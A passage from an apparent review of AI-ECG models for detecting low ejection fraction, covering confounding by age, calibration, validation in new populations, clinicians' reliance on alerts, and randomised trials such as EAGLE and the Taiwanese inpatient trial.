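Age is a more awkward case because networks can estimate it from the ECG and older people have more heart disease. A model may give an 80-year-old a high score partly because the tracing looks like that of an 80-year-old. The doctor already knows the patient's age and would count it twice by treating the score as independent evidence. Nyström and colleagues checked whether their gain from pre-training came only from age. After they added age and sex to the predictions, the best pre-trained network still had an AUC of about 0.85, against 0.81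 without pre-training. The network had therefore learned something beyond age and sex, although its score may still partly reflect both.

Accuracy can also differ between groups of patients for reasons other than shortcuts. *Artificial intelligence bias in the prediction and detection of cardiovascular disease* cites a model for valve disease with an AUC of 0.81 in patients aged 18 to 60 and 0.73 in those aged 81 and over. *Artificial Intelligence and ECG* describes a test of a model for low ejection fraction in almost 100,000 patients, in which the AUC was high in every racial and ethnic group.

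### Patients who never had the other test

A patient enters the training data only if someone ordered an echocardiogram, usually because of symptoms, a murmur or an abnormal ECG. The "healthy" examples are therefore mostly people in whom a doctor suspected heart disease. Shaulian and colleagues warn of this bias particularly in models for valve disease and for cardiac amyloidosis, in which abnormal protein builds up in the heart muscle. Researchers cannot estimate the size of the bias from the same records, because patients who never had an echocardiogram have no label.

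Researchers can avoid the problem by giving everyone an echocardiogram. The Know Your Heart study gave both an ECG and an echocardiogram to adults aged 35 to 69 from the general population of two Russian cities, whether or not they felt ill. Attia and colleagues ran the 2019 model on 4,277 of them without retraining it. Of these, 26 (0.6%) had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, compared with 7.8% of the Mayo Clinic patients.

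### The same threshold in a new population

At the original threshold of 0.256, the model flagged 118 of the Russian participants and found 7 of the 26 with a low ejection fraction. Its sensitivity had fallen from 86.3% to 26.9%. Its ranking of patients had worsened less, with an AUC of 0.82, so Attia and colleagues tried lower thresholds. The table shows what each would have required.

| Threshold | People flagged | Low ejection fractions found, out of 26 | Specificity | PPV |
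|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.256 (original) | 118 | 7 | 97.4% | 5.9% |
| 0.0239 | 1,131 | 19 | 73.8% | 1.7% |
| 0.0163 | 1,543 | 22 | 64.2% | 1.4% |
| 0.0127 | 1,866 | 24 | 56.7% | 1.3% |

Finding 22 of the 26 would have required echocardiograms for more than a third of the participants. The PPV is low largely because the condition is rare. Attia and colleagues calculated that the 0.0163 threshold, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have a PPV of 17% if 8% of people had a low ejection fraction and 37% if 20% did.

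The same data show poor calibration. A model is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so that about 30 of every 100 people with a score of 0.3 have the condition. All 118 flagged participants had scores of at least 0.256. If those scores had been accurate probabilities, 30 or more of the participants should have had a low ejection fraction, but only 7 did. AUC cannot reveal this error because it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. A clinician who took a score of "26%" literally would overestimate the risk by a factor of about four or more.

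Attia and colleagues could not say exactly why performance fell. The participants were younger and healthier than the Mayo Clinic patients, the ECGs came from different machines and needed extra processing, and the echocardiograms may have differed too. With only 26 cases, the sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 11.6% to 47.8%), but the fall from 86.3% is too large to be due to chance.

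Other models have performed better when tested in new settings. Bollmann and colleagues describe an independent comparison of low ejection fraction models in 1,203 patients, with cardiac MRI as the reference. AUCs ranged from 0.83 to 0.93, though all the models did worse in patients with atrial fibrillation or a wide QRS complex. *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* cites a European validation with a PPV of 39.9%, far above the Russian figure, but the review calls for tests outside hospital populations before anyone assumes similar performance there.

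The independent comparison covered only four of the 51 published models its researchers had identified, because they could not obtain the others. A hospital considering one of the other 47 has little evidence beyond the developers' own results, and would need to check the threshold against echocardiograms from its own patients.

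## How to check an output that is not visible on the tracing

A clinician at the bedside usually has a single alert and tracing from one patient, so they can't test the model's threshold as a hospital can on hundreds of its own patients. The natural response is to reread the tracing. How much this helps depends on how well an experienced reader can see signs of a condition considered invisible on the tracing.

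### How much readers can see

*Physicians and Machine-Learning Algorithm Performance in Predicting Left-Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Golany, Radinsky and colleagues, 2022) tested how well three senior cardiologists and three cardiology fellows could judge from 850 ECGs whether each patient's ejection fraction was normal or below 50%. About half of the patients had a low value. The physicians averaged 70% for both sensitivity and specificity. A neural network trained at the same Israeli hospital reached 78% for both, though the researchers appear to have chosen its threshold on the test ECGs, which would slightly inflate its results.

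The physicians often disagreed with one another. Their kappa was 0.50, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A clinician who asks a colleague to look at the same tracing may therefore get a different answer and not know which one is right.

Golany and colleagues then rescored the same answers, counting only an ejection fraction of 35% or less as low. The physicians' sensitivity rose to 84% and their specificity fell to 57%. Very weak ventricles evidently produce more visible signs. The fall in specificity is partly an artefact, because patients with ejection fractions between 36% and 49% whom the physicians had rightly called abnormal now counted as false alarms. The senior cardiologists caught 90.7% of the severe cases, compared with the network's 78%, but they also flagged almost half of the other patients.

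Teaching clinicians which ECG findings a model relies on may help them check its output. In Katsushika, Kodera and colleagues' *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* (2023), seven cardiologists judged whether patients had a reduced ejection fraction, before and after watching a video that explained six findings a model had relied on, including inverted T waves, low voltages and a prolonged QT interval. Their accuracy rose from 62.9% to 73.9%, but a before-and-after comparison of seven people cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of practice.

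A low ejection fraction is therefore partly visible on the tracing. Looking at the tracing can change a clinician's estimate, but only slightly, because the model has probably already used the signs the clinician notices. If the clinician's reading agrees with the model's output, the two should not be counted as independent opinions.

### Cardiologists with and without EchoNext

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Poterucha, Elias and colleagues tested what happens when cardiologists see the output of EchoNext, their model for structural heart disease. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, the hospital group where the team developed EchoNext, 13 cardiologists completed 3,200 ECG reviews, half with the model's help and half without. In the assisted reviews, they saw EchoNext's risk score (Medical Dialogues, *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors*).

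The cardiologists were right in 64% of the unassisted reviews and 69% of the assisted ones. EchoNext alone was right in 77%. The fuller results in AJMC (2025), a managed-care journal, show that these figures measure overall accuracy, although the hospital's announcement presents them as the share of heart problems identified. The assisted cardiologists had a sensitivity of 64.7% and a specificity of 72.4%, compared with 72.6% and 80.7% for EchoNext, so they missed more disease and raised more false alarms than the model.

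If the risk score is treated as a yes or no, and EchoNext was as accurate in the assisted reviews as in the whole set, then the cardiologists underrelied on it by rejecting at least eight correct outputs in every 100 assisted reviews. Whenever a cardiologist's answer differed from the model's, exactly one of them was right, so the gap of eight percentage points equals the correct outputs the cardiologists rejected minus the wrong ones they corrected. If they corrected five wrong outputs, for example, they must have rejected 13 correct ones. Overreliance may have occurred as well, since EchoNext was wrong in about 23 of every 100 reviews and the totals do not show how many of those errors the cardiologists accepted.

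The cardiologists had little basis for overruling EchoNext, which uses the tracing, age, sex and five standard measurements, such as heart rate and the PR interval. They had no medical history or examination findings, a limitation that the Spanish health site ICNS points out. In a clinic, a doctor may know that the patient wakes up breathless at night or had a normal echocardiogram last month, and overruling the model would be wrong less often than in this experiment. Elias, who led the project, says in *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (Physics World, 2025) that after reading more than 10,000 ECGs he still cannot see what the model detects. If he is right, clinicians will find useful checks mainly outside the tracing.

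### The quality of the recording

Clinicians can still use the tracing to check whether the model received a usable recording, since some faults are easy to see. If a technician swaps the two arm electrodes, lead I usually comes out upside down, and a loose electrode or a shivering patient blurs the line. A pacemaker also matters, because it starts the heartbeat from an unusual place and changes the shape of the QRS complex.

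Researchers often exclude certain recordings from their tests. *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, an independent test of the public version of EchoNext, left out ECGs with ventricular pacing, poor quality or reversed leads. A clinician who gets an alert from one of these recordings has no accuracy figures to go by. Bollmann and colleagues warn that two products sold in the United States to detect low ejection fraction should not be used on any paced rhythm.

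Sometimes the software cannot process the recording. Bollmann and colleagues describe a test at four US health systems in which 2,040 of 16,000 ECGs did not meet a device's input requirements. The device found 84.5% of patients with an ejection fraction of 40% or less when the researchers counted only the usable ECGs, but 76.5% when they counted all of them. A clinician should check that the model produced a result before taking the absence of an alert as reassurance.

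The models are known to perform less well in atrial fibrillation, but their output can still be useful. At the Heart Center Leipzig, one model's AUC was 0.815 in patients with this rhythm and 0.878 overall. Bollmann and colleagues add that atrial fibrillation and a wide QRS complex usually justify an echocardiogram anyway, so the weaker performance may matter less than it seems.

A clean recording does not confirm an alert. It only removes one reason to distrust it.

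### The patient's risk before the test

The chance that an alert is correct depends on how common the condition is among the patients tested. Suppose a hypothetical model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% is used on two groups of 1,000 people. In one group, 2% have the condition, as might happen in a screening programme. In the other, 20% have it, perhaps because they all came to a clinic with breathlessness.

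| | 2% have the condition | 20% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| People with the condition | 20 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 16 | 160 |
| Missed | 4 | 40 |
| Wrongly flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Correctly not flagged | 882 | 720 |
| Risk after an alert (PPV) | 14% | 67% |
| Risk without an alert | 0.5% | 5.3% |

In the screening group, an alert raises a person's estimated risk of a weak heart sevenfold, but six out of seven flagged people do not have one. A clinician should therefore not diagnose a weak heart or start treatment based on the alert alone. An echocardiogram may still be worthwhile, since about one scan in seven would find a case.

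A flagged patient in the breathless group probably has the condition, and the clinician would need a good reason not to arrange a scan soon. The decision is harder for a breathless patient without an alert, whose remaining risk of 5.3% is higher than the 2% that people in the screening group faced before any test. If the breathlessness was reason enough for an echocardiogram before the model's result, the patient should still have one.

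Clinicians can apply the same calculation to a single patient by using odds. An alert from this model multiplies the odds of disease by 8, which is the share of people with the disease it flags (80%) divided by the share of people without it that it flags (10%). If the model gives no alert, the odds are multiplied by about 0.22, which is the share of people with the disease it doesn't flag (20%) divided by the share of people without it that it doesn't flag (90%). A patient with a prior risk of 11% has odds of 1 to 8, so an alert raises the risk to about 50%.

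The calculated probability of disease is only as reliable as the sensitivity and prior risk used to calculate it. Sensitivity can fall sharply in a new population, as it did when the 2019 model was used in Russia. Clinicians can only estimate the prior risk, and symptoms are a better basis for that estimate than age, because the model's output may already reflect age.

The same pattern appears in a US emergency department study of 1,606 patients with breathlessness, summarised by Bollmann and colleagues. About 40% of the flagged patients had an ejection fraction of 35% or less, compared with about 3% of those not flagged. Bollmann and colleagues accept that a negative result might lower the priority of a scan in selected low-risk patients, but not that it rules out a weak ventricle in someone at higher risk.

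A model's score cannot replace this calculation unless someone has checked the model's calibration. The public version of EchoNext gave an average score of 0.40 for an ejection fraction of 45% or less in a population where 16% had one. For fluid around the heart, the average score was 0.39, but only 0.6% had it. Correcting for how common each condition was in the training data removed most of the error, but a doctor who saw the raw score would have no reason to suspect a problem.

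### Earlier tests and repeat ECGs

A recent normal echocardiogram is strong evidence against a low ejection fraction, unless something such as a heart attack has happened since. A normal scan from five years ago is much weaker evidence. If the clinician already knows that the patient has a low ejection fraction, an alert adds little, and the clinician can immediately recognise a missing alert as an error. Lee (2026) used this kind of information to recalibrate a model for each patient, and reports better accuracy and more consistent results in patients with other illnesses.

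Repeating the ECG takes a few minutes and can expose a misplaced electrode or a noisy recording. A second alert from a clean tracing is harder to interpret. If the two results were independent, two alerts from the invented model would raise a 2% risk to about 57%. If the model is reacting to a harmless, permanent feature of the patient's ECG, it will repeat the error, and the risk will stay at 14%, the same as after one alert. The true figure lies between the two, but researchers have too little data on repeat recordings to estimate it.

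Extra recordings may help modestly, based on one result for a different hidden condition. Chen and colleagues list a model that detects a tendency to atrial fibrillation from ECGs taken during normal rhythm. Its AUC was 0.87 with one ECG and 0.90 with several.

If the second ECG produces no alert, the clinician should not accept that result just because it is more welcome. A score close to the alert threshold can cross it because of a trivial difference between recordings. Some manufacturers restrict repeat testing, so the clinician needs to read the product's instructions before repeating the ECG.

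### What an echocardiogram settles

Unlike the other checks, an echocardiogram measures the ejection fraction directly. It can still be useful long after the patient has left. TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors* describes a man who came to a NewYork-Presbyterian emergency department in February 2025 with a cough and worsening breathlessness after exposure to wildfire smoke. Doctors diagnosed an asthma flare-up and sent him home. EchoNext later flagged his ECG, an outpatient echocardiogram showed a weakened heart, and he eventually received a transplant. A published success like this cannot show how often alerts help.

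The measurement is imprecise, so the scan result is less definite near the cut-off. Bollmann and colleagues report that false positives were common in this range in a comparison of four models.

An alert followed by a clearly normal scan may still have been a sign of early disease, as the follow-up in the 2019 study suggested. But if every false alarm could count as an early warning, no one could ever show that the model was wrong. Clinicians can avoid this problem by separating the patient's present condition from their future risk. If one good scan shows a normal ejection fraction, the alert was wrong about the patient's present condition. Only later scans can show whether it was an early warning. In the meantime, the clinician has no grounds to treat heart failure but should have a low threshold for another scan if symptoms appear.

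### Audits and missed cases

No clinician sees enough alerts to judge a model from personal experience. In the screening example, the first seven alerts would all be false for about one doctor in three, even though the model was working as described. Hospitals can learn more by pooling results from many patients.

The EchoNext team carried out such an audit without telling the treating doctors. Over eight months, they ran the model on ECGs from nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It flagged 9% of them, more than 7,500 people. Within a year, 55% of those flagged had an echocardiogram for other reasons, and nearly three-quarters of these scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

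The other 45% of flagged patients had no scan, so the model's true PPV in this population is unknown. It could be anywhere from about 40%, if none of them had the disease, to about 85%, if all of them did. NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning everyone flagged might have found about 2,000 more cases, assuming the unscanned patients were as likely to have the disease as the scanned ones. This estimate is probably too high, because doctors tend to order scans for patients who have symptoms.

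Missed cases are even harder to count, because doctors have less reason to scan patients without an alert. Suppose a hospital uses the invented model on the group in which 20% have the condition, and scans 90% of flagged patients but only 5% of the others. The scans will confirm 144 of the 160 correct alerts but find only 2 of the 40 missed cases. An auditor who looked only at scanned patients would calculate a sensitivity of 99% (144 of 146), when the true figure is 80%. The auditor would also calculate a specificity of 33% instead of 90%, because most healthy patients were never scanned.

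The auditor can correct for this by scanning a random sample of patients without an alert. If the 5% were chosen at random, the auditor could multiply the 2 missed cases by 20 to get the true total of 40, though the estimate would be very uncertain with so few cases. This is expensive in screening because few unflagged people have the disease. In the group with a 2% prevalence, 200 extra scans of unflagged people would find about one missed case. The Russian study could count the 2019 model's misses only because every participant had a scan.

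Hospitals also need to repeat their audits. Bollmann and colleagues note that accuracy can drift when a hospital changes its ECG machines or the way it records ECGs. An audit can provide the local sensitivity and specificity needed for the risk calculation, but it cannot show whether an individual alert is right.

### When a test cannot wait

Most of these checks assume that the patient can wait a few days for an echocardiogram. That is usually reasonable for a stable patient with a possible low ejection fraction, but not for someone who is severely breathless. When doctors suspect a blocked coronary artery, they count the delay in minutes. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* summarises a Taiwanese trial in which a model for detecting STEMI shortened the time between arrival and opening the artery from 96 minutes to 82.

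The clinician can still check the recording, weigh the symptoms and compare the tracing with an older one. A repeat ECG is more useful for a suspected occlusion than for a low ejection fraction, because an occlusion can change the tracing within minutes and may produce signs a reader can recognise. Blood tests for heart muscle damage can take hours to become abnormal. Coronary angiography would show whether an artery is blocked, but it is invasive and is also the first step of treatment, so the clinician has to decide whether to call in the emergency team before anyone can confirm the alert.

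## Trials of low ejection fraction alerts

For a stable patient, a low ejection fraction alert is useful only if a clinician acts on it, usually by ordering an echocardiogram. Studies of a model's accuracy don't measure how often that happens, so researchers have run randomised trials, in which chance decides whose clinicians receive the model's results. Three trials had reported results by September 2026. In the two that tested alerts in everyday care, clinicians who received them diagnosed more cases of low ejection fraction, even though at least half of the flagged patients had no echocardiogram during follow-up.

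### The EAGLE trial

The largest of the three, EAGLE, tested Mayo Clinic's own model at 45 clinics and hospitals in Minnesota and Wisconsin between August 2019 and March 2020. The sites included rural clinics and academic centres, according to Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*. Yao, Rushlow and colleagues published the results in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021).

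The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams rather than individual patients, which makes it less likely that a clinician who sees alerts will influence a colleague in the comparison group. The 181 clinicians in the alert group received the model's results, and the 177 in the usual-care group did not. The patients were 22,641 adults with no earlier diagnosis of heart failure who had an ECG as part of routine care. The model analysed the ECGs in both groups, so the researchers could also measure how often usual-care clinicians scanned high-risk patients without knowing that the model had flagged them.

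In *Clinical trial design data for electrocardiogram artificial intelligence-guided screening*, Yao, McCoy and colleagues (2019) describe a report that their team developed over four months with clinicians from several specialties. The negative version required no action, and the positive version suggested an echocardiogram. An email alerted the clinician to a positive result, and the clinician decided whether to order the echocardiogram.

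Within 90 days, clinicians newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 2.1% of patients in the alert group and 1.6% in the usual-care group, or about one extra diagnosis for every 200 people who had an ECG. The odds ratio was 1.32 (p = 0.007). The published confidence interval, 1.01 to 1.61, probably contains a misprint, because the other figures fit a lower limit of about 1.08. With either limit, the true effect could be much smaller than the estimate.

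The table separates the patients by the model's result. The diagnosis percentages, for flagged patients and for each whole group, come from the trial's published results. The patient and echocardiogram counts come from *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Thao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). Figures marked "about" are estimates from rounded percentages and could be off by a few patients.

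| | Alert group | Usual-care group |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 11,573 | 11,068 |
| Positive result | 692 | 664 |
| Positive result, had an echocardiogram | 343 (49.6%) | 253 (38.1%) |
| Positive result, new diagnosis | about 135 (19.5%) | about 96 (14.5%) |
| Negative result | 10,881 | 10,404 |
| Negative result, had an echocardiogram | 1,879 (17.3%) | 1,764 (17.0%) |
| Negative result, new diagnosis | about 108 (1.0%) | about 81 (0.8%) |
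| All new diagnoses | about 243 (2.1%) | about 177 (1.6%) |

### Half of the alerts led to no echocardiogram

In the alert group, 349 of the 692 flagged patients had no echocardiogram. Some of their clinicians may have had good reasons not to order one, such as a recent scan, so the figure does not directly measure underreliance.

About half of the flagged patients whose clinicians received the alert had an echocardiogram, but most of these scans would probably have happened anyway. In the usual-care group, clinicians ordered echocardiograms for 38.1% of flagged patients without seeing the model's result, presumably because of symptoms or other findings. The alert therefore changed the decision for only about 11 or 12 of every 100 flagged patients.

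The extra scans found low ejection fraction often enough to be worth doing. If every diagnosis came from an echocardiogram, about 39% of the scans in flagged patients found a low ejection fraction in the alert group, compared with about 38% in the usual-care group. The alert group's percentage should have been lower if the alerts had pushed clinicians into scanning people who obviously didn't need it. Per 100 flagged patients, the alert group had 11.5 more scans and 5 more diagnoses, so roughly 43% of the additional scans found a low ejection fraction, though that estimate is imprecise.

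This yield also suggests that the unscanned patients included many missed cases. Even if these 349 patients had a low ejection fraction only half as often as the scanned patients, almost 70 of them would have gone undiagnosed. Clinicians in EAGLE probably did more harm by ignoring correct alerts than by following wrong ones, since a wrong alert usually led only to an unnecessary scan.

The alert made more difference outside the hospital. Thao and colleagues report that 49.2% of flagged outpatients had an echocardiogram with the alert and 30.5% without it. The difference was almost 19 percentage points, compared with 11.5 among all flagged patients.

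### Diagnoses in patients the model called negative

About 108 of the 243 new diagnoses in the alert group, or 44%, were in patients without an alert. A negative result meant a much lower risk, but 94% of patients had one, so even a low rate produced many cases. Clinicians found these cases through ordinary care and would have missed them if they had ordered echocardiograms only for patients with alerts.

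The cut-off partly explains why the model missed some patients with a low ejection fraction. Mayo's researchers had trained it to find ejection fractions of 35% or less, but the EAGLE trial counted anything up to 50% as low. When Thao and colleagues used a limit of 40%, only 24 of the 102 diagnoses in the alert group came from patients with a negative result, so many of the missed patients had a mildly reduced ejection fraction. These counts include only the patients with negative results who were scanned, so the total number of misses is unknown.

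In EAGLE, clinicians ordered echocardiograms for 17.3% of patients with a negative result in the alert group and 17.0% in the usual-care group. These rates give no sign that clinicians skipped scans because of a negative result, which would be overreliance if the patient's symptoms called for one. Some clinicians could still have felt falsely reassured about individual patients without this showing in the overall rates.

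The negative patients also complicate the main result, because they were diagnosed slightly more often in the alert group (about 1.0% against 0.8%) even though nobody had received an alert about them. By a rough calculation, they account for about 20 of the nearly 60 extra diagnoses. Clinicians who received alerts may have become more watchful in general, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The difference among flagged patients, 19.5% diagnosed in the alert group against 14.5% in the other, is better evidence of the alerts' effect.

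### Hospital inpatients in Taiwan

An alert might add less in hospital than in primary care, because doctors already watch inpatients closely. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a different model on 13,631 inpatients at a teaching hospital in Taipei, none of whom was under a cardiologist's care. When the model flagged a patient in the alert group, a warning appeared on the doctor's screen.

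Tsai and colleagues assigned individual patients by medical record number, so the same doctor could receive an alert for one patient but not for another at equally high risk. Doctors might have learned from the alerts which patients to suspect and applied that to the comparison group, which would have reduced the measured effect.

Within 30 days, doctors newly diagnosed an ejection fraction of 50% or less in 1.5% of the alert group and 1.1% of the comparison group (hazard ratio 1.50, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 2.03). The gain was similar to EAGLE's but did not come from more scans, since 17.1% of patients in the alert group and 17.3% in the comparison group had an echocardiogram. Flagged patients in the alert group had fewer scans than flagged patients in the comparison group, as the next table shows.

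| Flagged patients | Alert group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 629 | 583 |
| Saw a cardiologist | 184 (29.3%) | 137 (23.5%) |
| Had an echocardiogram | 231 (36.7%) | 248 (42.5%) |
| Low ejection fraction among those scanned | 79 (34.2%) | 50 (20.2%) |

Tsai and colleagues suggest that the alerts led doctors to assess patients more carefully and call in cardiologists, who then chose the right patients to scan. This may partly explain the result. The warning labelled all these patients high risk, so doctors could not tell from it alone which of them to scan, but they could from a careful examination or a specialist's opinion.

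But consultations can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern also appears in flagged patients who never saw a cardiologist. In that group, doctors who received alerts ordered heart scans for 30.3% of patients, and 32% of the scans showed a low ejection fraction. Doctors without alerts ordered scans for 40.4%, and 18% showed one. The reason for this difference is unclear, but Tsai and colleagues suggest that doctors without alerts ordered more scans as a precaution. They added the consultation analysis after seeing the data and describe it as a source of hypotheses.

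A larger concern is that Tsai and colleagues changed the trial's main outcome. They had registered a study of 84,000 patients at several hospitals, with an ejection fraction of 35% or less within 90 days as the outcome. They reduced it to one hospital, raised the cut-off to 50% and shortened the follow-up to 30 days. They did not update the registry until October 2024, more than a year after the last ECGs in the study. They disclose this and argue that the new cut-off suits inpatients better, but a late change makes it harder to rule out that the results influenced the choice.

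The benefit of the alerts varied with ejection fraction and was clearest between 31% and 40%. At 30% or below, doctors diagnosed 15 flagged patients in the alert group and 17 in the comparison group. Doctors may already recognise the weakest hearts from symptoms, so an alert would add little. The original cut-off of 35% falls within the 31% to 40% range, so these results do not show whether the trial would have succeeded with it.

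### Pregnancy screening in Nigeria

The third trial tested screening for peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. Adedinsewo and colleagues randomly assigned 1,232 pregnant or recently pregnant women at six Nigerian hospitals to screening or usual care, and analysed 1,195 of them. Screening combined a 12-lead ECG model with a digital stethoscope that also used AI.

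*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) counts the result as positive, but it is weak evidence about alerts. Every woman in the screening group had an echocardiogram at the start because the protocol required it. Those scans could reveal low ejection fractions that usual care would have missed, whatever the models reported. The design also cannot show whether a clinician who receives an alert will order a scan.

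### The pooled estimate

Ahmed and colleagues combined the three trials in a meta-analysis and estimated that patients in the screening groups were 1.36 times as likely to receive a new diagnosis (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 1.64). They calculated that clinicians would need to screen 204 patients to find one additional case.

They first had to correct for EAGLE's assignment of teams. Patients of the same team tend to receive similar care, so 100 patients from one team provide less information than 100 patients from 100 teams. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect:

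design effect = 1 + (average cluster size − 1) × ICC

The intracluster correlation coefficient (ICC) measures how similar outcomes are within a cluster. Ahmed and colleagues used an ICC of 0.0017 and an average cluster size of 503 patients, which gives a design effect of 1.85. Dividing EAGLE's 22,641 patients by the design effect leaves an effective sample of about 12,216. This correction barely changes EAGLE's estimate, but it widens the uncertainty around it and gives the trial less weight in the average.

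The cluster size of 503 comes from dividing the patients among 45 clinics and hospitals, but the trial randomised 120 teams. With teams as the clusters, the average size is 189 and the design effect is about 1.32, so the main analysis probably reduced EAGLE's effective sample size too much. This mistake made little difference to the result, since the pooled ratio stayed between 1.35 and 1.37 when Ahmed and colleagues tried other ICC values in further analyses, which evidently did use the 120 teams.

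Their comparison of positive predictive values understates the yield in EAGLE. It reports that about 20% of scans after an alert found a low ejection fraction in EAGLE, against 34% in Taiwan. But EAGLE's 19.5% is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis, including those who had no scan. Among the patients scanned, the share was about 39%, slightly higher than in Taiwan.

Ahmed and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for their pooled result as high in the text but low in their table. They explain the low rating by noting that clinicians knew which group they were in and that the trials used different cut-offs, follow-up periods and devices. The low rating is more convincing for the pooled result, but it would be too harsh for the simpler conclusion that alerts lead to somewhat more diagnoses, which EAGLE and the Taiwanese trial both support.

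The pooled analysis found no clear change in the number of echocardiograms (risk ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.09), although clinicians responded to the alerts differently across trials. In EAGLE, they scanned more of the flagged patients, but only 6% of patients were flagged, so the overall rate rose by one percentage point. In Taiwan, scans did not increase even among flagged patients.

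### AIM ECG-AI, a trial that stopped early

Two of the three trials used models from Mayo Clinic, and EAGLE took place in a single health system. A larger American trial, AIM ECG-AI, was meant to test alerts more widely. Anumana, which has licensed Mayo's ECG algorithms, sponsored the trial. *A multicenter pragmatic implementation study of AI-ECG-based clinical decision support software* (Lopez-Jimenez, Alger and colleagues, 2025) describes its design.

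The trial alerted clinicians with a notice when they opened the patient's chart, whereas EAGLE used email. Lopez-Jimenez and colleagues planned to recruit about 790 primary care and cardiology clinicians and follow more than 32,000 patient visits. The main outcome was an ejection fraction of 40% or less within 90 days. They also planned to compare clinicians who used the software often with those who rarely opened it, and expected the main results in early 2026.

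The trial ended before that. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's registry entry, *A Multicenter Pragmatic Implementation Study of ECG-AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Software*, lists it as terminated with 11,610 patients. An earlier version, which MedPath reproduces, had a target of 50,198. According to Syfrah (2023), another copy of the entry with updates to September 2025, the trial ran from June 2024 to 30 May 2025.

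The registry entry gives no reason for the termination. The trial may have stopped because of slow recruitment, lack of money, technical trouble or disappointing early data, but no public evidence favours one of these explanations over the others. No results have appeared. Ahmed and colleagues found none when they repeated their literature search on 20 September 2026, though they still described the trial as ongoing.

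Even a full analysis of the 11,610 patients might be inconclusive. If they were split equally between the two groups and diagnosed with ejection fractions of 40% or less at the rates EAGLE found, there would be about 51 diagnoses with alerts and 37 without, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance. The missing results still matter, because a meta-analysis of only published trials will overstate the alerts' benefit if the unpublished trials found less.

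### Admissions, deaths and cost

No trial was designed to show that alerts prevent hospital admissions or deaths. In the Taiwanese trial, 4.3% of the alert group and 4.5% of the comparison group died within 30 days (hazard ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.17). Treatment for a weak ventricle works over years, so a month was too short to expect a difference.

An alert can lead to an earlier diagnosis without lengthening the patient's life. If it leads to a diagnosis in March that breathlessness would have prompted in September, the patient lives six months longer after diagnosis even if treatment achieves nothing. This apparent gain is called lead-time bias. Some people with a mildly reduced ejection fraction may also never become ill from it, and they would take drugs for no benefit. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that the existing trials cannot rule out either possibility.

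A trial would have to be much larger than EAGLE to show whether the alerts prevent heart failure. Thao and colleagues assume in their economic analysis that 9.8% of people with an untreated low ejection fraction develop heart failure each year, compared with 6.5% of those treated. At an ejection fraction cut-off of 40%, clinicians in EAGLE's alert group diagnosed about 29 more people than the usual-care rate would predict. At those rates of heart failure, treating all 29 would prevent roughly one case in the first year among 11,573 patients screened.

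Thao and colleagues therefore used a simulation to estimate the long-term effects. They measured benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of full health. Adding the model to routine ECGs raised lifetime costs by an average of $386 per patient and gained 0.0139 QALYs, about five days of full health. The cost per QALY was $27,858 overall and $1,651 in outpatients, both well below the $100,000 that American analysts commonly accept.

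The estimate depends mainly on the assumption that everyone diagnosed receives treatment and benefits from it as much as patients did in earlier drug trials. Assuming that they receive treatment is fairly safe. Thao and colleagues report that 95.3% of patients in the earlier pragmatic trial received at least one relevant prescription. When they assumed that only half were treated, the cost per QALY was slightly lower, at $23,328, presumably because spending on treatment also fell. They did not test whether treatment worked as well in EAGLE's own patients, whose illness clinicians often caught through an ECG taken for some other reason.

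Thao and colleagues also assumed that 33.8% of the flagged patients who had no scan had a low ejection fraction, a figure from earlier validation studies. In EAGLE, scans found an ejection fraction of 40% or less in only 22.7% of flagged patients in the alert group, and clinicians would normally scan the more worrying patients first. The simulation therefore probably includes too many untreated people, especially in the usual-care group, where more flagged patients went unscanned. This would make the alerts look more valuable than they are.

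The price of the software is uncertain too. Thao and colleagues assumed it was $50 per ECG and left out the cost of installing the system, training staff and monitoring the model's performance. Several of them have a financial interest in the result, because Attia, Friedman, Noseworthy and Mayo Clinic have licensed the algorithm to Anumana.

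## Why clinicians follow or ignore the alerts

About half of the patients with an alert in EAGLE had no echocardiogram during follow-up, and the trial's counts do not show why. A clinician who skips the scan because the patient had a normal one last month is probably right to do so. Skipping it because the alert arrived on a busy afternoon is underreliance, and may leave a weak heart untreated. To learn more, researchers at Mayo Clinic compared the clinicians who ordered scans most often with the rest, and interviewed some of the clinicians who had received alerts.

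### Clinicians who ordered the most scans

Rushlow, Croghan and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician Adoption of an Artificial Intelligence Algorithm*, analysed 165 clinicians from EAGLE's alert group. They defined adoption as ordering an echocardiogram after an alert, within three months according to AuntMinnie's *AI recommendations lead to more diagnoses of low LVEF*. Cardiovascular Business reports that the 41 "high adopters" were those who ordered at least 64.3% of the recommended scans. The high adopters diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 33.9% of their flagged patients, compared with 16.9% for the 124 low adopters.

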